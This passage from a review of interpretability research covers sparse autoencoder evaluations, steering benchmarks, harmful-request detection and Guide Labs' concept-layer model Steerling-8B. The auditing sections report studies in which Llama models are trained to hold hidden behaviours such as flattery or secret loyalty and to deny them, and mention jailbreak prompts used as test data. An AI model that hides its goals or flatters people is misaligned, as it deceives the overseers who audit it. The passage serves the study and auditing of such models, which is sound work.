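| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure comes from edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

The third version does best in the table, but it is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting value. A random direction in the space of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts did worse, explaining only about 0.6 of the variation, though the one with a random encoder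 still had label scores above 0.7 for roughly 30% of its features.

Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Random concept layers in image classifiers were accurate for a similar reason. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Their evidence suggests that a good label score is not enough to show that a feature is a concept the model uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes a similar objection in arguing for building concepts into models during training.

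### Steering and detection beside simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of finding and changing concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of existing SAEs, so each was supposed to have a matching SAE feature. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them, half with the concept and half without.

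The simplest alternative, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation vector of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it. Engineers can use the resulting direction like an SAE feature.

For detection, each method ranked new passages by how strongly they contained the concept. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering, a language model gave the steered text three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades (Clarity is also a harmonic mean).

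| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels explain much of the SAE's low detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This matched a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's internals. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept well may still work poorly for steering the model towards it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more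 abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen responded with better labels. Using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, they matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better overall, though steering and prompting were nearly equal at getting the concept into the text.

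Choosing the best matches is an easier test than taking 500 labels from an existing list. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so part of the improvement came from the selection. The result shows that a large dictionary contains some features that steer well and that people can find them with tagged data, but it doesn't show that a typical feature is reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for confirming labels than for running a product.

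### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

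The linear probe, which puts a weight on every number in the activation vector, was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns than a linear probe.

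A linear probe on the reconstructed vector x̂ also did worse than one on the original x, so some of the evidence of harmful intent was in the error term, which a list of features would not show.

The SAE helped Smith and colleagues debug their data. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before comparing the methods. But they think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had found that simple methods also pick up such accidental patterns. Their post about that research, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how they were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

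Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of their post that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find understandable concepts. Even if an SAE split every activation vector into perfectly understandable concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than a linear probe. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one of several disappointments, and that such a large gap still suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

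Marks's objection is fair as far as generalisation goes. It doesn't explain why information about harmful intent was missing from the rebuilt vector.

### Language models as auditors

Detection and steering both start with a concept someone has already thought of, but an auditor often doesn't know what she is looking for. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, and concluded that interpretability is less necessary for such tasks than he had thought.

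Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made this kind of test much larger and gave the auditor's job to a language model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times.

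| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from another model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer someone else began, with prompts from another model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The tools that do, taken together, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

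The SAE tool extracted the 50 strongest features for every token in 50 general prompts, then used a language model to discard tokens whose features had no common theme. This still left the auditor with a long list to search and no indication of which features were unusual. Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the auditor, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. An automated auditor therefore has some of the same difficulties as a person searching a long list, though a more capable one than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

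*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger auditors and behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30.

They used thousands of these experiments to test prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change a given behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. With the SAE, Opus could choose up to 32 tokens at a time, up to five times, and see the labels of the 15 strongest features for each token. It could therefore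 see up to 2,400 labels per question, far more than the 32 concepts that people saw in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study.

The labels did not improve its predictions, and neither did two newer tools that describe activation vectors in ordinary sentences. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings.

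Opus used what it read. The tools sometimes revealed a useful association, but about as often they misled Opus or left out what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both the thing in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For one of the sentence-writing tools, Karvonen and colleagues found statements that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A list of active features also shows what is present without showing what depends on what.

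The test was strict in that Opus could read features but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. An engineer with access to the model could do both, or could edit the prompt and see what happens. The tasks in *AuditBench* and this study also differ from a human investigation that lasts for weeks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar lesson from the second study, and considers it an unsolved problem to give automated auditors a clear advantage through such tools.

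### Discovery, and removing a known cue

After the negative results, Nanda thought that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery, where they suggest hypotheses that people then test in other ways. Errors matter less in discovery than in control, where a feature has to be right every time an engineer uses it. If she looks through 50 features and one leads her to a real fault, the other 49 have only taken some of her time.

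Attribution graphs are meant to supply the missing connections between features. For a single prompt, a graph shows how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the output. If each layer has 80 active features per token, a 50-token prompt in a 26-layer model has 104,000 features to connect. Researchers therefore remove the weaker links and features by computer, then adjust what remains by hand. One participant in the discussion with Marks praised this work for accepting that the features are not a "true basis" and need manual correction. The finished graph explains one prompt, and Gao and colleagues note that such detailed causal findings are hard to combine into a general account of the model's behaviour.

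The same participant doubted whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to the model's internals, or methods that don't require training a dictionary first. *AuditBench* suggests that for now SAEs often don't.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody expected. He thinks more of it lies in correcting a known problem when the data needed to isolate it are missing. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession are correlated in the training data, so the classifier learns to use gender. Marks and his co-authors applied a method called SHIFT to this task in their work on sparse feature circuits. A person looks at the features that influence the classifier and switches off those related to gender. The method doesn't require anyone to collect biographies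 in which gender and profession are unrelated, or to label anyone's gender.

A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well on this task too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the original method will work on harder ones. He maintains that the argument still holds where no list of words captures the unwanted cue, for instance if a model tells people what they already believe instead of what it has worked out. Another commenter asked whether such cases would arise in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

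Marks says the only other technique he knows of that can remove a cue under these conditions is a concept bottleneck, where the concept is a named part of the calculation before anyone needs to switch it off.

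## A language model built on a hundred thousand concepts

The concept bottleneck that Marks has in mind requires a list of concepts before training starts. A classifier of biographies might need a few dozen. A general language model writes about everything from recipes to number theory, so someone has to choose concepts for all of it and mark where they occur in the training text. In August 2026, the AI developer Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built this way, with 33,732 named concepts and another 101,196 unnamed ones. Guide Labs also designed the tests behind all the Steerling results below, which come from its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

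### The argument for building concepts in

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text. Guide Labs argues that this doesn't push the model to organise its activations into units a person would recognise, so the units people try to find with tools applied after training may not exist. A probe can detect a concept in the activations even if the model doesn't use it, and SAE features depend partly on random starting values.

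Two training runs can produce models with almost the same accuracy but contradictory explanations, where a feature counts for a decision in one model and against it in the other. Better tools would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly faithful explanation depends on which run produced the model. Guide Labs fixes the list of named concepts before training, so every run uses the same ones.

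It calls a model inherently interpretable if the training procedure secures five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** a concept's stated contribution predicts how the output changes when someone changes the concept.
- **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model met during training.
- **Interpretation:** the concept's name accurately describes what its number encodes.
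- **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

Leakage breaks the interpretation condition without affecting nativeness, agreement or validity. None of the five conditions limits the number of concepts, although SENN's definition did, and none requires that a person be able to use the explanation.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues more broadly for treating concepts as a basic design choice, like how a model splits text into tokens. She also lists problems that this choice doesn't solve. Somebody has to decide whose concepts the model uses, and fixing them too early may merge distinctions that the model would otherwise have learned. Separate concepts also don't automatically combine by reliable rules. A reader can't tell from a list containing "refund" and "refusal" who refused what. Researchers also have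 no shared benchmark for comparing built-in concepts with those they extract after training.

### Two smaller designs

Two earlier kinds of language model also have readable parts built into the calculation. Concept bottleneck language models (CB-LLMs), which Chung-En Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, send information to the output through named concepts and a second, unlabelled pathway. Gao and colleagues explain that adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from the unlabelled pathway. One network is trained to detect the concepts in that pathway, while the model is trained to make the detection fail. If this works, a person can change a concept without a hidden copy of it undoing the change.

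The concepts in CB-LLMs are specific to a task, such as world, sport, business and technology news for sorting news articles. Guide Labs considers these concept lists well made but far too narrow for a model that has to handle code, mathematics and scientific writing.

Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, use several "sense vectors" for each word in the vocabulary instead of a list of concepts. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers meant to capture the word's different meanings. The model uses the context to give each sense vector a weight of zero or more, adds up the weighted vectors and converts the sum into scores for possible next words. One sense of "bank" might raise the scores of words about money, and another the scores of words about rivers.

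A sense vector pushes the output in the same direction in every context, and only its strength changes. The whole prediction passes through the sum of these vectors, so there is no residual. But someone has to inspect the senses before they can be named. Each sense also belongs to a single word, so none of them represents something like a formal tone, which many words create together.

### From 14 million tags to 33,732 labels

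Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built its own, called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks, usually of 150 to 256 tokens.
2. Have the language model Mistral Small 3.1 tag each chunk with words or phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, including 14 million different ones.
3. Sort the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together.
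4. Have Mistral grade the coherence of each cluster, and discard about 17,000 that score too low.
5. Have Mistral write a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster.
6. Merge near-duplicates in several rounds.

The number of concepts depends partly on settings that could reasonably have been different. Guide Labs chose 80,000 clusters because coherence had stopped improving at that number, and it set the similarity thresholds for merging by trial and error.

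The merged list has about 33,600 concepts that describe content. Guide Labs added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732, although the paper also gives that figure for the merged list alone. The list follows the mix of the training text, so 38% of the concepts are about science, and technology and the social sciences account for 15% each. An auditor checking the model for flattery, one of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, would therefore be searching a list made up mostly of topics.

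Running Mistral on all the training text would have been slow, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller network to assign concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks. To check the labels, it had Mistral rate how well they fitted samples of the text. A rating of 2 means a concept is weakly or tangentially present, and 3 means it is moderately present.

| Labels | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
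| Mistral's original tags | 3.62 |
| Atlas concepts derived from those tags | 3.50 |
| Concepts that the small network assigned to new chunks | 2.94 |

Steerling learned from the kind of labels in the table's last row. Guide Labs counts any rating of 2 or more as a success, which is lenient. Human raters scored small matched samples about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, so the table may somewhat understate the labels' quality. The check is still not very independent, because Mistral wrote the tags, named the clusters and graded the results.

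### How the concept layer works

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, called masks, and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about, rather than writing from left to right. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns how to handle missing words, which provides a baseline for measuring how much each input word matters. The concept layer also works in ordinary left-to-right models.

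For each position, the main network produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model calculates the score of a possible token y by multiplying h by that token's output weights, W_y, and adding up the products. Steerling first splits the vector:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The named concepts supply k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where each activation k is between 0 and 1 and each K is a direction that the model learned in training. The unnamed concepts supply û in the same way. The residual ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û. Because the output step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

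score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Each named concept contributes its activation kᵢ times a weight, Kᵢ·W_y, which is the same for every input. Steerling is therefore closer to a concept bottleneck model with fixed weights than to SENN. Here is an invented example for the token "goal":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "association football" | 0.9 | +4.0 | +3.6 |
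| Named: "match reporting" | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| All other named concepts | | | −0.2 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | +2.9 |
| Residual | | | +0.7 |
| Score | | | 8.0 |

The model can choose among 100,281 tokens, so a complete table of weights for the named concepts would have 3.4 billion entries. Adding the unnamed concepts would bring it to 13.5 billion, about 3,000 times as many as in the last layer of LF-CBM for ImageNet. The table never changes, but it is too large for a person to learn.

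The list for a single token is much shorter. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each token to its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest unnamed ones. A complete explanation of one token's score therefore has at most 160 concepts plus the residual. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed a limit of 32 concepts for a whole explanation, but here each of the hundreds of tokens in an answer can have up to 32 named concepts.

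Steerling's explanations therefore cover a chunk at a time, adding up each concept's contributions to all the tokens in the chunk. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a concept that adds 3 points to one token's score and subtracts 3 from another's has a total of zero and drops out of the ranking.

### How the concepts get their meanings

Training, rather than the structure of the layer, has to make the concept "association football" respond to football. To do this, Guide Labs adds several terms to the usual training penalty for wrong predictions.

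A concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so the model calculates the probability that at least one token expresses it:

1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. During training, the calculation uses only the masked tokens. The model gets nearly full credit wherever in the chunk the 0.9 falls, so these labels are better evidence that a passage is about football than that a particular word is.

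Guide Labs reports a concept loss of 0.002 for Steerling, but this rounded figure is too coarse to show how well the model recognises concepts. Nearly all 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. In the test of the labelling network, each chunk had about eight. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

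A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent the part of h that the correct named concepts don't capture. An independence loss discourages them from duplicating the named ones, but it penalises only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that uncorrelated concepts can still carry information about one another.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during pretraining, the long first stage of training. The model has no correct labels when people use it, so Guide Labs phased out the replacements during mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. By the end, the model used only its own predictions, so it no longer had this protection against leakage.

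Another measure, concept alignment, is how well each concept's effect on the output matches its name. A program lists the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most, and Mistral rates how well they match the name from 1 to 5. For "academic publishers", for example, "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as good matches. Steerling averages 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 that they mostly do. This is some evidence that the names fit the weights. But the measure would not detect a concept that raises the scores of the right tokens while being active in the wrong places.

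### A sum that is always exact

Guide Labs stresses that the split into named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual is exact, with no approximation. This follows from the definition of the residual. Replacing ε with h − k̂ − û gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were useless. Suppose the main network's vector gives a token a score of 10:

| Concept layer | Named | Unnamed | Residual | Total |
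|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures most of the score | +6 | +3 | +1 | 10 |
| Produces nothing | 0 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| Produces random values | +7 | −12 | +15 | 10 |

The equation also means that, unless someone intervenes, the output step receives the same vector it would receive without a concept layer, so the concepts describe the prediction without changing it. An SAE with its error term added back has the same property.

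Steerling's concepts can still differ from SAE features because they were present while the main network was learning. To keep the network from relying on the residual, Guide Labs randomly removed part of it, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training. The company also tried leaving the residual out entirely, which forces the whole prediction through the concepts, but this weakened the model's abilities too much.

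The split is useful for editing concepts. If someone lowers kᵢ and leaves the residual unchanged, every token's score changes by exactly the amount set by the weights. Recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change.

### The share that belongs to named concepts

Because the sum is always exact, the important question is how much of it the concepts supply. Guide Labs measures this by ignoring signs:

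concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|).

After mid-training, the average was 0.876, meaning that named and unnamed concepts together explained nearly 88% of each prediction. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and four times as many can be active at a token. The published results for this measure don't separate the two groups, so a model whose named concepts supplied 80% of the total and one whose named concepts supplied 5% could both score 0.876.

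After training, someone has to work out what the unnamed concepts represent, as with SAE features. Unnamed concepts also weaken the argument about different training runs, because nothing ensures that concept 4,017 means the same thing from one run to the next.

The formula can also understate the residual's effect on the final score. Suppose the named concepts add 6 points to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1.5. The concept contribution is 11 out of 12.5, or 0.88, but the final score is 2.5, and the residual supplies 60% of it. Guide Labs trains the two groups of concepts to be independent, but they can still push a particular token's score in opposite directions.

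### What happens as the model grows

Guide Labs tested whether adding a concept layer hurts performance more in larger models. It trained four families of small models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. The company tracked how prediction error fell as it used more computation for training.

The largest training budget the paper lists for these models is about 50 times the smallest, or about 30 times if we count only models with a concept layer. That range is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude of compute" the paper describes. Steerling used nearly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these concept-layer models, so applying the results to it means extrapolating a long way.

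Extrapolating from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual value was 2.72. But measuring how much the concept layer raised that loss would require comparing Steerling with the same model without the layer. Guide Labs concludes from the small models that the layer adds a small, fixed amount to the loss. In both pairs, however, the models with concepts improved faster as computation increased. If those trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Guide Labs offers a more plausible explanation, which is that the concept layer hurts the smallest models most. In that case, the measured trends don't establish how much the layer would raise the loss at larger scales.

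That burden is easy to calculate. With n named concepts, m unnamed ones and vectors of length d, the concept layer has about

2dn + 512m + 512d

parameters. The number 512 comes from a method of compressing the unnamed directions. The layer grows in proportion to d, while the main network grows with d² times its number of layers, so the layer's share shrinks:

| Model | Main network | Concept layer | Layer's share |
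|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test model | 9.2 million | 73.6 million | 89% |
| Largest test model | 5.7 billion | 313 million | 5% |
| Steerling-8B | About 8 billion | About 330 million | 4% |
| Steerling with 1 million named and 3 million unnamed concepts | About 8 billion | About 9.7 billion | 55% |

The first three rows all use the same 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and the last row applies the formula to a list of that size. The layer would be larger than the rest of the model unless Guide Labs compressed the named directions. The falling overhead therefore shows that a fixed list adds proportionally less to a larger model, but it doesn't show that the overhead would stay low if the list grew with the model.

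Guide Labs also reports that the concepts themselves improve with scale. All four of its measures got better as the small models received more computation, and it used these trends to predict Steerling's results:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling after mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (0–1) | 0.915 | 0.876 |
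| Concept alignment (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept contribution looks close to its prediction, but the residual's share was 12.4%, nearly one and a half times the predicted 8.5%. The independence loss was better than the table's prediction, but a more detailed fit, which treated model size and amount of text separately, had predicted 0.62. That fit also suggested that independence improved mainly with more parameters and alignment mainly with more text.

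Training one model for longer didn't steadily improve it either. During Steerling's pretraining, concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs blames a training schedule that hid too many words and reduced use of correct labels. Mid-training repaired some of the damage. Instruction training, which teaches the model to answer requests, then raised the concept contribution to 0.893 and alignment to 3.81, but it also raised the independence loss to 2.86, its worst value at the end of any stage.

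These trends support the claim that larger models fit the labels better and use the concept layer more. Guide Labs goes further and concludes that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. But all four measures come from formulas or Mistral's ratings, and a person looking at a larger model would still face the same 33,732 names.

### Performance beside other language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling with models of similar size that other developers released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows average scores on seven standard tests for the base models, and on six tests for the versions with instruction training:

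| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes the base model as within about 10% of the others' average. It scores 6 points below their average of 58, a gap of 11%. The other developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this is a respectable result for an interpretable model. For the instruction-trained versions, which people would normally talk to, the gap is 12 points on an average of 45, or 26%.

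The concept layer may account for little of either gap. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code, and the schedule that hid too many words lowered scores on general knowledge. A mid-training run of 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and a gentler schedule, raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. The comparison with other developers' models also reflects differences in data, computation and training mistakes. Comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model trained identically but without the concept layer would isolate the layer's effect.

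### Steering with a built-in direction

To steer Steerling towards a concept, an engineer adds the concept's direction K to the network's internal vectors at a chosen layer and every later one. Software sets the strength so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. This is similar to steering with an SAE or a difference in means, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so it doesn't have to be estimated. But the change passes through several non-linear layers before it reaches the concept layer, so the exact sum can't predict the resulting text.

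Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts with a method adapted from *AxBench*. A language model graded each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two average grades:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
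| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts, mostly uncommon ones, did not become active at any steering strength, so having a concept in the architecture was not enough to make it controllable. Guide Labs attributes this to the validity condition, because the model was never trained with an added direction.

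To fix this, Guide Labs added concept directions during mid-training at tokens whose labels matched, then trained the model to activate the concept there and to favour words typical of it. A smaller experiment compared the same mid-training with and without these exercises. With them, the overall steering score rose from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly because the text was better, and scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

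Steering the mid-trained model scores 1.15, which matches prompting in the pretrained one. But mid-training may also have made the model better at following prompts, and there is no prompting score for the mid-trained model, so the match doesn't show that steering has caught up. The overall score averages each grade across texts before combining the grades, so texts that express the concept badly and texts that read badly can offset one another. When Guide Labs combined the grades for each text first, the mid-trained model scored 0.96. None of these scores is comparable with the *AxBench* results, which include a third grade for following instructions.

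Steering away from a concept takes an extra step. Subtracting the concept's direction lowers the scores of related tokens but raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic publishing, subtraction promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore also lowers the final scores of tokens the concept favours, without changing the others.

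The test with 72 concepts measured only how well the model adds a concept. The use Marks describes requires removing one, such as gender from a classifier of professions. Steerling has named concepts for demographic references, so an engineer could find the relevant ones without first interpreting thousands of features. But even if she suppressed those concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual might still carry information about gender. The independence loss only partly limits this.

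Guide Labs sees steering as the last step of a repair. An engineer would read the concepts behind a bad output, look up similar training text and then steer the model away from the concept responsible. For the lookup, Steerling converts its internal vector for a passage into a search query over the 11 billion training chunks. When Guide Labs searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index, the right one was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. So the search works, but the text it finds didn't necessarily cause the output, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that it did.

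### What people judged in the naming study

Guide Labs also ran a study with people, to find out whether Mistral's names for the Atlas concepts make sense to them. For each concept, a program listed words that are unusually common in the chunks with that label. It ranked each word by

lift = (frequency in chunks with the concept) ÷ (frequency in all chunks).

In the first part, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, judged 17% incoherent or noisy, and rated the rest borderline.

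In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of these concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby branch of the subject classification | 2.08 |

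The Atlas names beat a human name in 62% of paired comparisons, counting ties as half. Participants gave low scores to names taken from other concepts, which shows that they weren't approving every plausible name. The Atlas names also did better where the word lists were clearer, as one would expect if Mistral was describing a real pattern. But the study covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the list, and Guide Labs accepts that it doesn't validate each of the others. Some concepts also need expert knowledge that the participants may not have had.

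The word lists came from the labelled training text, not from Steerling's activations, so the study tests the names in the library. A well-named concept could still be active for the wrong reasons inside the model. Alignment scores and the concept loss address this possibility, but without human judges.

The participants also didn't see an explanation of any text Steerling had generated, and, as in De Santis and colleagues' study, they didn't have to predict a model's answers. To test whether Steerling's explanations are actionable, researchers could show one group its ranked concepts for a passage and ask what would change if they edited the prompt or suppressed one of the concepts. A second group would do the same task with only the prompt and the output.
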